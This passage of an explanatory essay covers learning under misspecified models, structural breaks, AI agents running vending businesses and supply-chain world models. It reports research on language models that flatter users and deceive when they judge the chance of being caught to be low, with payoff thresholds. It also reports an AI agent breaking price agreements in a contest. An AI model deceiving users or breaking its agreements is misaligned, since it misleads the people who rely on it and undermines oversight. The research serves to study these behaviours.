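Some equilibria leave errors that a monitor could detect. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units, or charge 10 and sell 2 units. It considers only a limited range of demand curves, none of which fits both figures. If it always charges 2, its best-fitting curve makes 10 look more profitable, and if it always charges 10, its best-fitting curve makes 2 look more profitable. In equilibrium it charges 2 about 35 times out of 36 and predicts sales of 6.7 units at the higher price, more than three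 times the real figure. It keeps trying both prices but never learns the real demand curve, because that curve is not among those it considers.

A wrong model can also be harmless. A worker whose tax rate rises with income will underestimate the tax on extra earnings, and work too much, if she assumes that tax is a fixed share of her income. If she instead fits a straight line with an intercept, her model still has the wrong form, but Esponda and Pouzo show that she learns the right average rate on extra earnings and chooses the right amount of work.

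### Misbehaviour in AI systems

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use these ideas to explain why language models flatter users, make things up and deceive. In their model of flattery, an AI system can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H. The system, however, assumes that the two probabilities add up to one, so it has a single parameter θ for the chance that agreement wins approval. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting value is

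θ = πp_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose that users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. A system that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6 and concludes that users would approve of only 40% of corrections. It therefore keeps agreeing and never observes the actual approval rate for corrections. A system that starts by correcting users estimates θ at 0.1 and keeps correcting them. If both approval rates are below 50%, whichever option the system chooses makes the other look better, so it switches back and forth. The system settles on honesty wherever it starts if the approval rate for corrections (p_H) is above 0.5 and the rate for agreements (p_S) is below 0.5. A system with a correct model would choose honesty whenever p_H is higher than p_S.

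The paper uses the same mathematics to explain made-up answers, with fluent falsehood in place of agreement. In its model of deception, the system knows the payoffs but is unsure how likely it is to be caught. In the paper's experiment, the payoff is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for failed deception, so deception has a higher average payoff than honesty if the chance of being caught is below 45%. If the system's model rules out any chance above 45%, the system will keep deceiving however often it is caught.

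These results depend on strong assumptions, namely that the world never changes and that the system learns by Bayes' rule, has two actions and holds a belief with one parameter. Xu and colleagues also assume the false belief rather than deriving it from language model training. They call a behaviour "rationalizable" if some belief that fits the data could justify it. The theorem they rely on shows that every lasting behaviour is rationalizable, but some rationalizable behaviours may not last. For example, a system that can believe the risk is either high or low may try deception, get caught often and stop for good.

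The experiments covered six language models, including GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the flattery experiment, the models saw their last ten choices and the approval each one received. The results broadly matched the theory. The models were honest where only honesty won approval, had mixed outcomes where both choices usually won it, and switched frequently where neither did. But a simple habit of repeating whatever won approval and switching after a failure would produce much the same pattern, so the experiment does not show that the models hold the assumed belief.

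The deception experiment is weaker evidence, because system prompts set the models' beliefs. Models with an overconfident prompt deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught, while those with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. This shows that a prompt can outweigh evidence, but not that trained models have such fixed beliefs without such a prompt.

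Xu and colleagues propose building AI systems that cannot predict that deception will be safe. How much a system must overestimate the risk of being caught depends on the stakes. If the reward for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, deception would be worthwhile on average up to a 90% chance of being caught, so a minimum estimate of 60% would no longer keep the system reliably honest. Its model would also be deliberately inaccurate, which could distort other plans that depend on the same estimate.

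### Structural breaks

Economists call a lasting change in the relation between variables a structural break. Suppose the seller has learned the true demand and sells an average of five units a week at a price of 5, with random variation of about one unit. Then a rival opens nearby and demand falls to 8 − p, so sales at the same price average three.

The seller's forecast fails because it assumes the old relation still holds, and the sales record contained no sign of the rival. Recovery can also be slow, since a forecast that averages the last 50 weeks is still 4.6 ten weeks after the break. An average of the last four weeks catches up in four weeks, but random variation then shifts it by about 0.5, compared with 0.14 for the 50-week average. Just after a break, repeating last week's sales can give a better forecast than a model that was correct before the break.

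In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a standard test for a break at a known date. It compares one model fitted to the whole record with two models fitted separately to the periods before and after:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

S is the sum of squared errors of the single model, S₁ and S₂ are those of the separate models, k is the number of parameters in each, and n is the number of observations. A large F means that splitting the record improves the fit more than chance would.

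The seller's test compares average sales before and after the rival opened. With 50 weeks of earlier records, a drop of two units typically exceeds three standard errors after three weeks. A drop of half a unit takes about 129 weeks to reach three standard errors, and another break may have happened by then. If the seller does not know the date of the break, it has to test many dates and take the largest result. A common version of this search needs a threshold of about 3 standard errors instead of 1.96 to keep false alarms at 5%.

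A break may also coincide with the agent's own action. If the seller raises its price in the week the rival opens, it cannot tell from total sales which of the two drove customers away. A seller with several shops can raise the price in only half of them. A fall in sales at every shop then points to the rival, and an extra fall at the shops with the higher price points to the price. The comparison exaggerates the price effect if customers switch to the seller's cheaper shops.

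### AI agents that run shops

Language models already run small businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI firms and similar companies. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could message the agents with requests.

IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) summarises one such project, which Andon Labs ran with Anthropic. In the first phase the agent could find suppliers, set prices and manage stock, but its mistakes and the discounts that people exploited together kept it from making a profit. Discounts are a simple case of the Lucas critique. Once customers learn that asking for a discount works, more of them ask, so sales before the first discount are a poor guide to income after it. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions,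 extra tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes how an agent manages a vending business for a simulated year, with five runs for each model. Some suppliers try to exploit the agent. GPT-5.1 did poorly, and Andon Labs suspected that it trusted its suppliers too much. The model paid one supplier before it had the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks.

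Checking sales forecasts alone would not expose a mistake about costs. Suppose demand is 10 − p, where p is the price, and each item costs the seller 4, but the seller believes it costs nothing. To maximize profit, the seller charges 5. It correctly predicts sales of 5 and makes a profit of 5. At a price of 7, it would sell only 3 items but make a profit of 9. An agent therefore has to check its predicted costs against its invoices as well as its predicted sales against its actual sales.

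An agent with competitors must also predict what they will do. Vending Times reported on a 2026 contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so an agent that had used the price agreement to forecast its rivals' prices would have been wrong. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

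It is unclear whether the models recognised that they were in an experiment, so they might treat real competitors differently. A final balance also doesn't distinguish errors in an agent's world model from errors in its decisions.

### Modelling medicine supply chains

The SAILS team, led by the start-up HASH, is building world models for a larger economic system. HASH/ARIA's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes the team's ARIA-funded work in 2025 on the supply of medicines. The team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It worked with the University of Oxford and others to turn the processes these professionals described into mathematical models.

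The interviews revealed faults in the models that companies already use. Production plans often assume standard processing times, yields and delivery times that differ greatly from the real ones. Even small differences add up over a long order. If each of ten successive steps takes 11 days instead of the planned 10, the order is ten days late. Planners also reported that their forecasts were consistently wrong in some markets, that the COVID years still distorted estimates, and that planning systems did not yet include expected changes such as tariffs.

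Planners correct these errors by hand, much as Lucas's forecasters adjusted their intercepts. A correction can fix the next forecast, but if nobody records the reason for it, the fault stays in the model and the next planner has to discover it again. The COVID years also show that an agent should not always discard old data after a break, because once a disruption ends, records from before it may be more useful than the most recent ones.

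In a post for Ink & Switch, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH explains that the team's models are Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. A token might represent a batch of vaccine, and a place might represent a lorry, a warehouse or quarantine. Events such as a delivery or a failed inspection move the token, with random delays. In HASH's version, each token can also carry quantities that change continuously, such as the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life.

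Suppose a vaccine shipment is late and its container is warming up. A controller could let the shipment continue, put it in cold storage, change its route or send replacement stock. The model simulates the results of each choice, including shortages elsewhere. The controller tries to reduce waste, delay and cost, but it must never deliver a batch that has failed a quality check or still needs one.

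People may also respond to what the controller does. Suppose a model treats hospital orders as a measure of need, and the controller sends scarce medicine to the hospitals that order most. Hospitals would then have a reason to order more than they need, and the model would count the extra orders as greater need. A safety proof based on the old pattern of orders would no longer apply.

HASH/ARIA recommend introducing these systems in stages. A company first combines its data and writes down how it makes decisions, then adds monitoring and predictions. Next, the system recommends actions for people to approve and logs each decision with its result to help improve the model. Automatic action comes last, after experts have checked the model and it has been tested under many scenarios. HASH/ARIA have also generated artificial supply-chain data for building prototypes, but they acknowledge that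 companies need their own data to tell whether a system fits their needs.

HASH planned trials with multinational companies for 2026 to test its assumptions and find out how the systems fail. Ammann's programme at ARIA has since cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications like this one, although existing projects will run to their scheduled end.
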